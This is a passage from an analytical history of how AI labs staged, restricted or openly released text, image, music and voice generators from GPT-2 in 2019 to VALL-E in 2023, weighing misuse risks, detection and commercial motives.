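The company also gave the larger versions to selected partners before releasing them to the public. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for bias, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect text from fine-tuned versions.

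#### Whether people believed the text

OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers in the Cornell research judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. The researchers were imitating a disinformation operation, so a person generated many samples and selected some to show to readers. The 72 per cent figure therefore reflects a person and the model working together, and is weak evidence of what the model could do unattended.

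In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. Text from the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI concluded that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's, and became more inclined to release the full model.

This argument from marginal risk is sound but incomplete. The full model added little credibility partly because OpenAI had published the 774-million version three months earlier. Compared with the 355-million version, the full model added 0.84 points. A lab that releases a model in small enough steps can always show that the next step adds little. Credibility ratings also don't measure everything that makes a larger model useful to an abuser, such as how many drafts they have to throw away.

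#### Whether extremists could use it

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. This was the strongest argument against release among the partners' findings, because people who have the weights can fine-tune the model. The researchers showed that extremists could do this, though not that any had, and people were already writing propaganda for all four causes without language models.

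OpenAI chose its own partners, which was a weakness of the arrangement. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, because outside auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The Middlebury researchers did report an unflattering result, so there is no obvious sign of this problem with GPT-2.

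#### Whether software could detect it

OpenAI trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to distinguish GPT-2's output from web pages. It detected text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time. OpenAI did not think this was good enough to use without other evidence, such as information about the account that posted the text. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

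An accuracy of 95 per cent is too low because a detector could still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose machines wrote one in every hundred posts on a website, and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of post. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 written by machines and 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts would have human authors. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about nine in ten flags would be correct.

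Publishing the detector also had a cost, as OpenAI acknowledged, because anyone who wanted to evade it could now test their text against it.

#### Whether anyone misused it

By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It wrote that it could not be aware of all threats. Threats involving downloaded copies were especially hard to detect, and a competent spammer would have had little reason to disclose the method.

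The search still provides some evidence against strong demand among criminals for machine-written English in 2019. Anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version from August, and readers found its output nearly as credible as the full model's. If demand had been strong, the search would probably have found some trace of it. Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of the release, later wrote that this kind of research generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. Three months between versions may have been too short for anyone to build a business on them.

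### How long the restriction lasted

The day after the announcement, Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated that training a copy of GPT-2 would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He thought another organisation would need at least a couple of months to do it.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. At least a few labs held back deliberately, influenced by OpenAI's decision. Hugging Face chose not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, noting that this was equivalent to what others had already made public.

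The restraint ended that same month, when two graduate students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and put their version online, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Neither had a background in language modelling. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger text generator. When OpenAI published its own weights in November, models of that size had been publicly available for about two months.

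OpenAI gained roughly six months by withholding GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes the purpose as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Researchers produced detectors for generated text and studies of its credibility in that time, but evidence that society did anything to adapt is harder to find.

### The debate over the decision

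#### Publicity

Howard reported that the academic reaction was mostly negative, with complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model but not academics. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

Howard replied that the complaint about novelty missed the point. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of a published model, but it amazed every layperson he had spoken to, and showing that something is possible is often the most important step in developing a technology. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for some time, but few people took notice until they saw the samples. He also pointed out that OpenAI's staff had written a lot about the social effects of AI, so they were unlikely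 to have invented the concern for GPT-2.

I find the accusation of bad faith weak, because a company can be sincerely worried and also enjoy the attention. But the EFF's complaint holds up, because giving the model to reporters before independent experts made it harder for the public to learn how dangerous it was. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted" (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

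#### Evidence of danger

OpenAI's announcement listed imagined abuses and included some samples, which the EFF considered nothing like a rigorous risk assessment. In *OpenAI*, an essay in The Gradient urging the company to publish the model, Hugh Zhang (2019) pointed out that the animals in the sample story about unicorns had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He thought none of the samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. However, he had looked at the wrong page of unselected samples. After one of GPT-2's creators corrected him, he wrote that the actual unselected samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories.

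In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Eric Zelikman answered that much abuse doesn't require text that stays coherent for a whole page. His main worry was astroturfing, in which an organisation fakes grassroots support for its position. During an American dispute over internet regulation, someone had submitted huge numbers of fake public comments, and people noticed because the comments followed nearly the same template. A text generator could word each comment differently at almost no cost. He added that fake news had never needed to be consistent or convincing, since it mostly repeats its headline.

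Zelikman warned of astroturfing, a more plausible danger than the fake newspaper articles that got most of the attention. But his argument was also a prediction, and it applies to the smaller versions of GPT-2 too, since a weak model is best at short comments. If astroturfing was the main threat, OpenAI should have been more careful with the versions it did release.

#### Public awareness as a defence

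Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones. A deception loses much of its power once people know it is possible, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anybody from it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop has done relatively little damage because everybody has heard of it. On this view, the best protection against machine-written text is to make it widely available, as Lyrebird had argued about cloned voices.

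Zelikman doubted that scepticism would work as well for text, because people communicate almost entirely through written and spoken language. If readers can no longer assume that a person wrote a comment, they need another safeguard, and he found drawbacks in each option. Websites could verify every user's identity, but this would end anonymity, and people could sell verified accounts. Readers could trust only people they know, but they would end up in echo chambers. Longer posts would be harder to fake, but only until the models improved.

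Zhang's argument has the same gap as Lyrebird's, since OpenAI's announcement had already made people aware of GPT-2 without giving them the weights. He accepted that a short delay might be sensible for some deceptive technologies, and said OpenAI should commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one of them. OpenAI ended up doing something fairly close to this.

#### Harm to research

Researchers build on each other's published models, and a lab that withholds one forces others to spend time and money repeating the work. Google had released BERT, a comparable language model designed for analysing text, less than half a year earlier, and the EFF credited it with a wave of new research. The EFF feared that OpenAI would make secrecy respectable for companies that already had commercial reasons to prefer it. It also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as an experiment in "responsible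 disclosure", which in computer security means telling a software maker about a flaw and keeping it from the public until it is fixed. Nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake text this way, and waiting would not reduce the danger.

OpenAI addressed some of this. In May it published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, so that outsiders could study how to detect generated text without having the weights. Its partners had the full model. These measures helped a handful of institutions but did little for independent developers. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher who defended the decision, told Zelikman that it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built things with GPT-2.

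Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown graduates, told MIT Technology Review that large language models were the best available tools for identifying text generated by those same models, so withholding GPT-2 slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Experiments with another text generator, Grover, provided some support for this.

#### Ease of replication

OpenAI, its defenders and its critics all agreed that others would soon reproduce GPT-2, but they disagreed about whether this made the delay pointless. Howard thought a few months of warning were valuable, and compared releasing such a model without notice to a zero-day attack, in which hackers exploit a software flaw before anyone has had time to fix it. But he pointed out that a price of $100,000 would not stop a government planning to interfere in an election, and would often exclude the small organisations that might help to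 defend against it. He ended by saying that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

The restriction may still have stopped petty criminals, the group Brundage and colleagues had expected restrictions to work best against. The lack of recorded misuse does not show whether it did.

Others defended the decision as practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating some. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker NVIDIA, thought staged release had not been particularly useful for a model that people could copy so easily, but might set a useful precedent. This is probably the best argument for what OpenAI did, though it supports trying out a procedure and does not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

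### Grover, CTRL and StyleGAN

Other developers' decisions about which generative models to withhold, and for how long, varied too much to suggest that text generators seemed uniquely dangerous in 2019. If they had, other developers should have withheld them too, and for longer than generators of other kinds.

In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model the same size as GPT-2 that specialises in news. A user supplies details such as a headline, a date and the name of a website, and Grover writes a matching article. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built it to study machine-written disinformation before it became common, and described the threat as "real and dangerous" in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*.

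"Defending Against Neural Fake News" reports a test in which online workers rated the trustworthiness of 100 articles each of genuine news, human-written propaganda, Grover's imitations of genuine news, and Grover's rewrites of the propaganda. Three workers rated each article on a scale of one to three. The human-written propaganda scored 2.19, and Grover's rewrites of it scored 2.42. Grover's imitations of genuine news scored lower than the originals. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the scores may reflect polished style more than whether anyone would believe the claims.

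Zellers and colleagues then tested how well detectors could distinguish new machine-written articles from human-written ones. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and a large supply of real news. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The best detectors based on other models reached 73 per cent, while a detector based on Grover itself reached 92 per cent.

The way Grover selects words probably explains why it is best at detecting its own text. To avoid nonsense, it discards the least likely candidates at each step and picks from the rest. Human authors use an unlikely word now and then, so a long text without any is suspicious. But a detector can identify this absence only if it assigns nearly the same probabilities as the generator did, and Grover is the model best placed to do that.

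Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing generators was "critical" because defenders would otherwise have little protection. They estimated that an attacker could build the largest Grover for about $35,000, including the data, yet they initially gave that version only to researchers. Their detection results support this compromise better than full publication, since defenders can use a model that the public doesn't have. The results are also evidence against withholding the largest version from defenders, because accuracy fell to about 80 per cent when a medium-sized Grover was used to detect text generated by the largest.

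Salesforce went further in September with CTRL, a text generator with 1.63 billion parameters. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the largest publicly released so far. Users steer it with control codes, labels at the start of the text that indicate what kind of writing should follow. A web address can serve as a code, even if the page does not exist. Given an invented CNN address dated 2007 about a president meeting a British prime minister, CTRL wrote a report with a London dateline about George W. Bush and Tony Blair. With the year changed to 2018, the leaders became Donald Trump and Theresa May.

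This is very close to the first item on OpenAI's list of malicious uses, and Salesforce published all the trained models anyway. Keskar and colleagues argued that openness is central to science and that voluntary moratoriums have a poor history. Before the release, they worked through scenarios of abuse and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to which OpenAI also belonged, to review their plans. They published the model with a code of conduct, which they acknowledged had no legal force, and invited users to report by email what they were doing with it. None of these measures could stop a determined abuser, but Salesforce sought more outside scrutiny before publication than the EFF thought OpenAI had.

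OpenAI and Salesforce made opposite decisions about similar models within seven months. Both models wrote text, so the kind of output cannot explain the difference. Timing may explain part of it. By the time Salesforce released CTRL, the Brown students had released their copy of GPT-2, so CTRL added less risk than it would have in February.

NVIDIA's StyleGAN shows how differently a developer could treat an image model. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* introduced it in December 2018. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and both improve by competing. StyleGAN's generator turns random numbers into settings that control style, so users can vary a face in a controlled way. StyleGAN was mainly meant to produce varied, high-resolution faces, according to *A review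 of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) and its applications* (2021).

NVIDIA published StyleGAN's code and weights, and does not appear to have discussed misuse in the paper. This Person Does Not Exist, a website that used StyleGAN to show an endless series of invented faces, became popular in the same month that OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Brundage and colleagues had already printed a row of synthetic faces, ending with output from the NVIDIA system on which StyleGAN builds, to show how quickly image generation was improving. There were grounds for concern about such faces, because someone who runs fake social media accounts needs profile pictures as well as posts, and nobody can trace an invented face to a real person.

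The likeness explanation fits StyleGAN better than a general fear of synthetic images does. StyleGAN generated faces of nobody in particular, so it could not directly do to actresses what the deepfake software had done. But likeness does not explain why OpenAI restricted GPT-2, which produced text and could not copy a face or a voice. One of the four imagined abuses was impersonation, but the other three did not require pretending to be a particular person.

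NVIDIA apparently published the weights of its face generator but not those of its largest text generator, so the face generator's release is weak evidence that NVIDIA was more open than OpenAI. By August 2019 NVIDIA had trained a text generator with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, but OpenAI knew of no public release at the time of a text generator even as large as GPT-2. Worries about misuse could explain the difference, but the larger model was also expensive to train and of little use to anyone without a lot of NVIDIA's hardware.

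## Access rules for text, image and voice generators, 2020 to 2022

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, as an online service without releasing the weights. Microsoft later sold voice cloning in a similar way, and OpenAI did the same with its image generator DALL-E 2.

A lab that sells access has to decide who may use the model and for what. These rules are more specific than a general warning, and we can compare when labs relaxed them with other events. Other developers didn't rely on selling access. Google gave outsiders no access to its image generator Imagen, Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, and individual programmers put voice-cloning software online for free.

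### GPT-3 as a service

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. A customer's software sends it some text and receives a continuation, and the customer can set it a task by including a few worked examples. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models:

1. Sales would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have benefited from the weights.
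3. OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access, which it could not do after publishing a model.

The second reason explains why OpenAI offered a service but not why it withheld the weights, since a developer can offer a service and also publish the weights, as Stability AI later did. The other two do, because if OpenAI had published the weights, competitors could have hosted GPT-3 and undercut its prices, and spammers could have run private copies. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted the contrast between selling access and the company's handling of GPT-2. In September 2020 OpenAI granted Microsoft, its main investor, an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

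OpenAI's safety reason was more than a pretext, because the company adopted controls that probably reduced its sales. It began with a private test, chose its customers and reviewed each product before launch. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how risky it was and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. They were wary of "open-ended" products, which let people produce large amounts of text on any subject with little effort. A customer could make a product safer by limiting the output's length, keeping it to one topic or having a person check it. OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, spam or astroturfing.

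OpenAI had feared much the same abuses from GPT-2. In a later submission to an American government agency, it wrote that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish GPT-2's weights. Yet after publishing them, it withheld GPT-3's. If labs had based access on past misuse, little misuse of one text generator should have led to a more open release of the next. OpenAI noted that GPT-3 was far more capable, so GPT-2's record may have been a poor guide. That is reasonable, but it means OpenAI was acting on the misuse it expected rather than the misuse it had seen.

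OpenAI was less strict about bias, although it acknowledged that its models' biases would show up in their text. An article in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on harm from AI, pointed out that vetted businesses could use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still examining it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the article's author that the company had let commercial use and this research happen in parallel, and that "maybe that should change for future models".

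On 18 November 2021, 17 months after the launch, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries and said its progress on safeguards had made this possible. Competition may also have contributed, because EleutherAI had given developers an alternative in June by publishing the weights of GPT-J, a much smaller model than GPT-3. OpenAI kept its rules on use and did not release GPT-3's weights.

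### Jukebox, a singing model with open weights

On 30 April 2020, six weeks before it announced the GPT-3 service, OpenAI published Jukebox, a model that generates songs. A user chooses an artist and a genre, supplies lyrics, and gets a new recording in the artist's musical and vocal style. OpenAI released the weights, the code and thousands of samples it had not hand-picked, according to the accompanying paper, *Jukebox* (2020).

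A four-minute song at CD quality consists of more than 10 million numbers, too many for a model to predict one by one while keeping the melody coherent. OpenAI's Jukebox therefore compresses the sound first. One network replaces short stretches of audio with codes from a list of 2,048, at three levels of detail. At the coarsest level, each code stands for 128 of the original numbers. Another network predicts the coarsest codes in order, given the artist, genre and lyrics. Further networks add the finer codes, and a decoder turns the result back into sound. OpenAI trained Jukebox on 1.2 million songs labelled with their artists, so the model could learn each artist's distinctive sound.

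When OpenAI announced *Jukebox*, it did not warn about impersonation and mentioned only that it was researching issues such as bias and intellectual property. The model's largest network had 5 billion weights, over three times as many as GPT-2. The announcement thanks Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, two of OpenAI's policy staff who had worked on the GPT-2 release, for their feedback.

The most likely reason for this relaxed approach is the model's limitations. Jukebox took about nine hours to produce a minute of audio, added audible noise and rarely produced a repeating chorus. An impostor could not have used it on a phone call. OpenAI also shared it with ten musicians, who found no immediate use for it in their work, so the company had little to sell. We would expect an open release here whether OpenAI was acting on concern about misuse or on commercial interest, so Jukebox does not help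 us choose between those explanations. But it is evidence against the idea that OpenAI restricted every model that could imitate a real person's voice.

### How text-to-image diffusion works

DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all make pictures by diffusion, a method in which a network learns to remove noise from images. The details differ, but the basic steps are the same:

1. During training, software mixes a captioned picture with random noise. In the usual recipe, noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1. When a is close to 1 the picture is nearly clean, and when a is close to 0 it is almost pure noise.
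2. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and a representation of the caption, and learns to estimate the noise.
3. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network estimates, and repeats this many times until an image emerges.

The caption helps the network because a blur is easier to interpret when you know it is supposed to be a cat. To make a picture follow the caption more closely, the software can estimate the noise twice at each step, once with the caption and once without, and exaggerate the difference.

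The same method can edit photographs. A user erases part of a picture, and the model fills the gap to match the surroundings and the text prompt. Someone can upload a photo of a neighbour and put them in a new scene, even though the model has never learned what the neighbour looks like. Image services therefore need separate rules for uploads.

Stable Diffusion needs less computing power because it adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the picture. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and the compressed version contains 16,384. Stability AI expected the model to need 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory, which many people who played computer games already had.

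### DALL-E 2's waiting list and its rules on faces

OpenAI first showed DALL-E 2 to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It warned in a document on the risks, quoted by the AI Incident Database, that people could use such models for "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content". It also acknowledged that demonstrating the technology might encourage others to invest in it, which no access rule could prevent. OpenAI then gave more people access over seven months.

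| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Rule on faces |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 200 trusted users | OpenAI asked them not to share realistic faces |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | The same |
| 20 July | A million people from the waiting list, by invitation over several weeks, with paid credits | No uploads of realistic faces and no likenesses of public figures |
| About 20 September | The same group and later invitees | Users could upload and edit faces |
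| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | The same |
| 3 November | Developers too, through an API | The same |

OpenAI changed its reason for restricting faces between May and July 2022. In May, Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, linked the rule to bias that the model had picked up from its training data. By July, the company was concerned with deception. *DALL·E now available in beta* (OpenAI, 2022) described blocking uploads of realistic faces and realistic pictures of real people, and no longer mentioned a ban on sharing invented faces. The July rules are what we would expect from a lab that wanted to protect people's likenesses. The May rule also covered invented faces, so not every restriction on faces counts as protection for real people.

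OpenAI dealt with bias separately, by changing how DALL·E 2 handled requests such as "firefighter" that did not specify race or gender. In the company's own tests, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, according to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

OpenAI also prohibited sexual, violent and political images. It filtered requests and uploads and limited how many images people could make, as The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reported. It removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, but the filter discarded more pictures of women than of men, so the model drew men more often and its bias got worse. OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training.

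The preview gave OpenAI better data on misuse than it ever had for GPT-2. By 18 May users had made over 3 million images. According to Jang, the company's systems and users had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of those flags. Even if people had shared every image, that would come to fewer than 1,500 flags and about 450 violations. These users knew that OpenAI had selected them and was watching, so the figures are weak evidence of how the public would behave. OpenAI had set its original restrictions before it had any such data, but it was now loosening them after finding little abuse, as the recorded-misuse explanation predicts.

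When OpenAI allowed DALL-E users to upload faces in September, it told them that it had improved its safety system. The company had built "new detection and response techniques", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022). OpenAI also cited requests from users who wanted to try out hairstyles and edit family photos, and said a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to show patients possible results, according to the letter quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022).

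OpenAI did not mention Stable Diffusion, whose weights had been public for about four weeks. Anyone with a suitable computer could already edit faces without OpenAI's permission, so the ban on uploads protected people less than it had in July. OpenAI removed the waiting list eight days later, when DALL-E had more than 1.5 million active users, by the company's count in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The timing suggests that competition hastened these changes. But OpenAI had been admitting more people since May and had announced its million invitations a month before Stable Diffusion came out, so it would probably have opened the service eventually.

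### Imagen and the problem of training data

Google announced Imagen in May 2022, a month after DALL-E 2, with a paper and selected samples. Its researchers cited the risk of misuse as a reason not to release the code or a public demo. They were most specific about the training data, which came partly from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that they knew contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They also found that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to depict some professions according to Western gender stereotypes.

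OpenAI had found similar problems in its own models but released the models to customers while it worked on fixes. Google wanted more safeguards first, perhaps because it needed the revenue less and, as a household name, had more to lose from an offensive picture. In November 2022 it announced a very restricted demo in an experimental app, where people could design imaginary cities and cartoon monsters from a limited set of words.

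By then Stable Diffusion had been available for more than two months, so restricting Imagen did little to stop forgers, who could already use another company's model. If the ease of copying a model had been all that mattered, Google should have opened Imagen much further. It may have held back because it worried about offensive output, since a racist picture made with Imagen would still embarrass Google.

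### Stable Diffusion's open release

Stability AI, a start-up, announced Stable Diffusion in August 2022. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of the German university LMU Munich led the work, with support from EleutherAI and LAION, which built the image collection. Stability AI first gave the model to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures, and reported controversy among AI researchers over the coming public release. Stability AI released the model to the public on 22 August.

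The public got Stable Diffusion's weights and code and could run the model on most recent consumer hardware, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). Willison (2022) summarised the licence as permitting commercial use but prohibiting uses including breaking the law, generating false information and discriminating against people. Stability AI told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility".

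Stability AI also supplied a safety classifier, a program that checks each finished picture and removes unwanted ones. It ran on the user's computer, unlike OpenAI's filters, which ran on OpenAI's servers, where users could not change them. Stability AI noted that users could readily adjust the classifier's settings. The classifier could keep users from seeing a pornographic image by accident, but it could not stop anyone who wanted to make one.

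Stability AI published the weights despite knowing the risks. In the model card, a document describing the model's uses and limits, the company listed impersonation without consent, disinformation and sexual content among the possible abuses. It also acknowledged that the training data, a later and larger LAION collection, contained adult material and mostly English captions. Google had regarded similar data as a reason to withhold Imagen. Because the two companies decided differently, it is hard to argue that the kind of output determined either decision.

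Stability AI argued that the technology would "transform the way we communicate" and asked outsiders to help improve it. Openness also suited its business because the company was new and competing with OpenAI, the free model attracted users and developers, and it sold image generation through its own service, DreamStudio. It later announced $101 million in funding for open-source AI. Commercial interest can therefore lead a company either to publish its weights or to keep them private, depending on whether it already has customers to protect.

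### The FTC workshop on voice cloning

American regulators were discussing voice cloning before any of these image generators existed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, held a public workshop on it on 28 January 2020. The FTC's *You Don't Say* (2020) lists the speakers, who included a federal prosecutor, someone from a children's hospital who worked with patients unable to speak, an actors' union official, ethicists and experts on detection. Ashish Jaiman of Microsoft was the only panellist from a leading AI developer. Google and Baidu, which had published the best-known cloning papers, had no speakers there.

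Mona Sedky, a Justice Department lawyer who specialised in online fraud, called herself the "voice of doom". She said criminals usually avoid speaking to victims because it takes time, leaves evidence and requires acting skills that many of them lack. Voice cloning would make it easier to pose as someone else. She expected more "grandparent scams", in which a caller pretends to be a relative in urgent need of money, and more fraud by people impersonating business contacts, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A criminal could send a fake email from a manager, then call in the manager's voice.

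Sedky also mentioned harms beyond fraud, including fake sexual videos for blackmail and a bogus call with investors to move a share price. Rebecca Damon of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA worried about performers' livelihoods and described how a forged recording could ruin a broadcaster's credibility just before a big story. But patients could benefit. John Costello of Boston Children's Hospital explained what it meant for people with diseases such as ALS, which gradually paralyses the body, to keep a voice of their own.

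The evidence for fraud with cloned voices was thin. The scams were common, but the FTC wrote only that cloning "may make it harder" to recognise them. Sedky reported an "enormous uptick in communication-focused crime", but attributed it to fake video, fake audio and other tools for hiding one's identity, without separating out cloned voices. VentureBeat's article on the workshop added that the security company Symantec had come across at least three cases of fraud with cloned voices by September 2019. The speakers therefore had a few cases and a plausible account of how cloning could help with an existing crime, but nothing close to a record of widespread abuse.

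### Consent for cloned voices at Microsoft

Jaiman told the workshop that Microsoft required proof of the speaker's consent before a customer could create a voice clone, and that it could cut off the service if it saw misuse. Microsoft made this service, Custom Neural Voice, generally available in February 2021, but only to customers whose applications it approved. The speaker had to record a statement giving permission, and software compared the voice in the statement with the voice in the training recordings. This would stop a customer from cloning a celebrity's voice from interviews. Microsoft later said it had restricted access because people could use the technology to impersonate speakers and deceive listeners.

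Any customer of Microsoft's cloud service could use its preset voices without such approval. Unlike Google in 2018, Microsoft was selling both kinds of speech at once, and they relied on similar technology. The difference in its rules therefore supports the likeness explanation much more strongly than Google's did.

Legal liability would explain these rules about equally well. An actor whose cloned voice appeared in an advertisement could sue, and a recorded statement of permission would help Microsoft's defence. Sedky thought existing law clearly covered fraud with a cloned voice, but was unsure whether acquiring the clone without permission was itself a crime. Microsoft kept its approval process while free substitutes spread.

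### Free cloning code and Tortoise

Real-Time Voice Cloning, the free 2019 version of Google's method, included both code and trained weights. A user with some technical skill could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of speech without permission from Google or the speaker, though the imitation was often poor.

In spring 2022 the programmer James Betker published Tortoise, a much more natural-sounding system. Working alone, he had trained it on about 50,000 hours of speech with a home computer worth around $15,000. To copy a voice, a user supplied at least three clips of about ten seconds each, and Betker recommended taking them from YouTube interviews, audiobooks and podcasts. The system was slow, taking about two minutes to produce a medium-sized sentence on an older graphics card.

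Tortoise worked so well that Betker wondered whether the project was "ethically unsound". The decision to release it rested on five reasons, given in Betker's *TorToiSe* (2022):

- It was mainly good at reading books and poetry.
- Its training data did not include the voices of public figures, and its imitations of them would not fool most people.
- A larger model could probably overcome both limitations, so Betker withheld the details of the training.
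- A separate detector could identify Tortoise's output.
- If one person with a home computer could build it, any motivated company or government could too, and it was better for everyone to know what was possible.

The first two reasons concern marginal risk, but they apply better to politicians and celebrities than to ordinary people. A scammer imitating someone's grandson only has to convince a frightened relative for a few minutes. Betker also included several ready-made voices with the program and said users would recognise many of them. The detector was of no use to a person on the phone. It was perfect on the project's own samples, but that is an easy test, and Betker warned that someone could fool it.

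Withholding the training details was a more thoughtful measure. Betker published the strongest model available to one person, whereas OpenAI had started with a weak GPT-2, and tried to slow down anyone building a stronger one. This could work for a while, but Betker had also publicly described the system's architecture and noted that it used standard components. The last reason resembles Lyrebird's argument about public awareness and has the same weakness.

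### The hazards that developers named

| Output | Hazards that developers stressed | What the strictest rules controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Spam, astroturfing, harassment and other deception, with bias as a separate problem | The purpose and design of a customer's product |
| Music | Bias and intellectual property | Nothing comparable, since OpenAI published Jukebox's weights |
| Images | Bias, sexual and violent content, fake pictures of real people | The content of each picture, and whose face was in it |
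| Cloned voices | Impersonation and deception | Whether the speaker had consented |

Developers mentioned bias for nearly every kind of output. Betker, for example, warned that Tortoise would do badly with strong accents and the voices of minorities because most of its training data came from audiobooks. But only Google treated bias as a major reason to keep a model from the public altogether. Most developers treated it as a defect they could work on after release. They chose their customers or blocked certain requests mainly to prevent deliberate deception.

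The rules also differed because some abuses are easier to recognise than others. Software can look for nudity in a picture or a famous name in a request. A reader can't tell from a single product review whether it is one of ten thousand fakes, so OpenAI examined what GPT-3's customers were building. Similarly, a listener can't tell whether a cloned voice reading a harmless sentence is a patient's own or was copied without the speaker's permission. The rules for text, images and voice may therefore have differed partly because of what a company could check, even where it was equally worried about all three.

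## Voice models withheld and text models opened, 2023 to 2024

In January 2023, researchers at Microsoft described VALL-E, a generative model that could imitate a stranger's voice from three seconds of speech. Google's 2018 system had needed only five seconds, but listeners could hear a difference between the clone and the real person. In one of Microsoft's tests, listeners rated VALL-E's clones almost as close to the speaker's voice as real recordings.

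In January 2023, Microsoft published a paper and samples for its voice-cloning model, VALL-E, but did not release the model. Meta did the same with Voicebox five months later, while releasing the weights of its text generators. OpenAI used a cloning model to sell speech in preset voices, but let only a few partners clone voices with it. The start-up ElevenLabs sold voice cloning to the public, and people abused it within days.

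### Speech as a sequence of codes

VALL-E works much like a text generator, but it predicts pieces of sound instead of words. To get those pieces, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, used EnCodec, a program that Meta had published for compressing audio. The system works in four steps:

1. EnCodec cuts a recording into 75 slices per second and describes each slice with eight codes, each from a list of 1,024. Ten seconds of speech becomes 6,000 codes instead of 240,000 numbers.
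2. The first code of each slice carries the broadest information, including much of what identifies the speaker. One network predicts these first codes in order. In symbols, it learns p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, text), the probability of each code given the earlier codes and the words to be spoken.
3. A second network adds the other seven codes, which carry finer detail. It handles all the slices at once, so this step is fast.
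4. EnCodec turns the codes back into sound.

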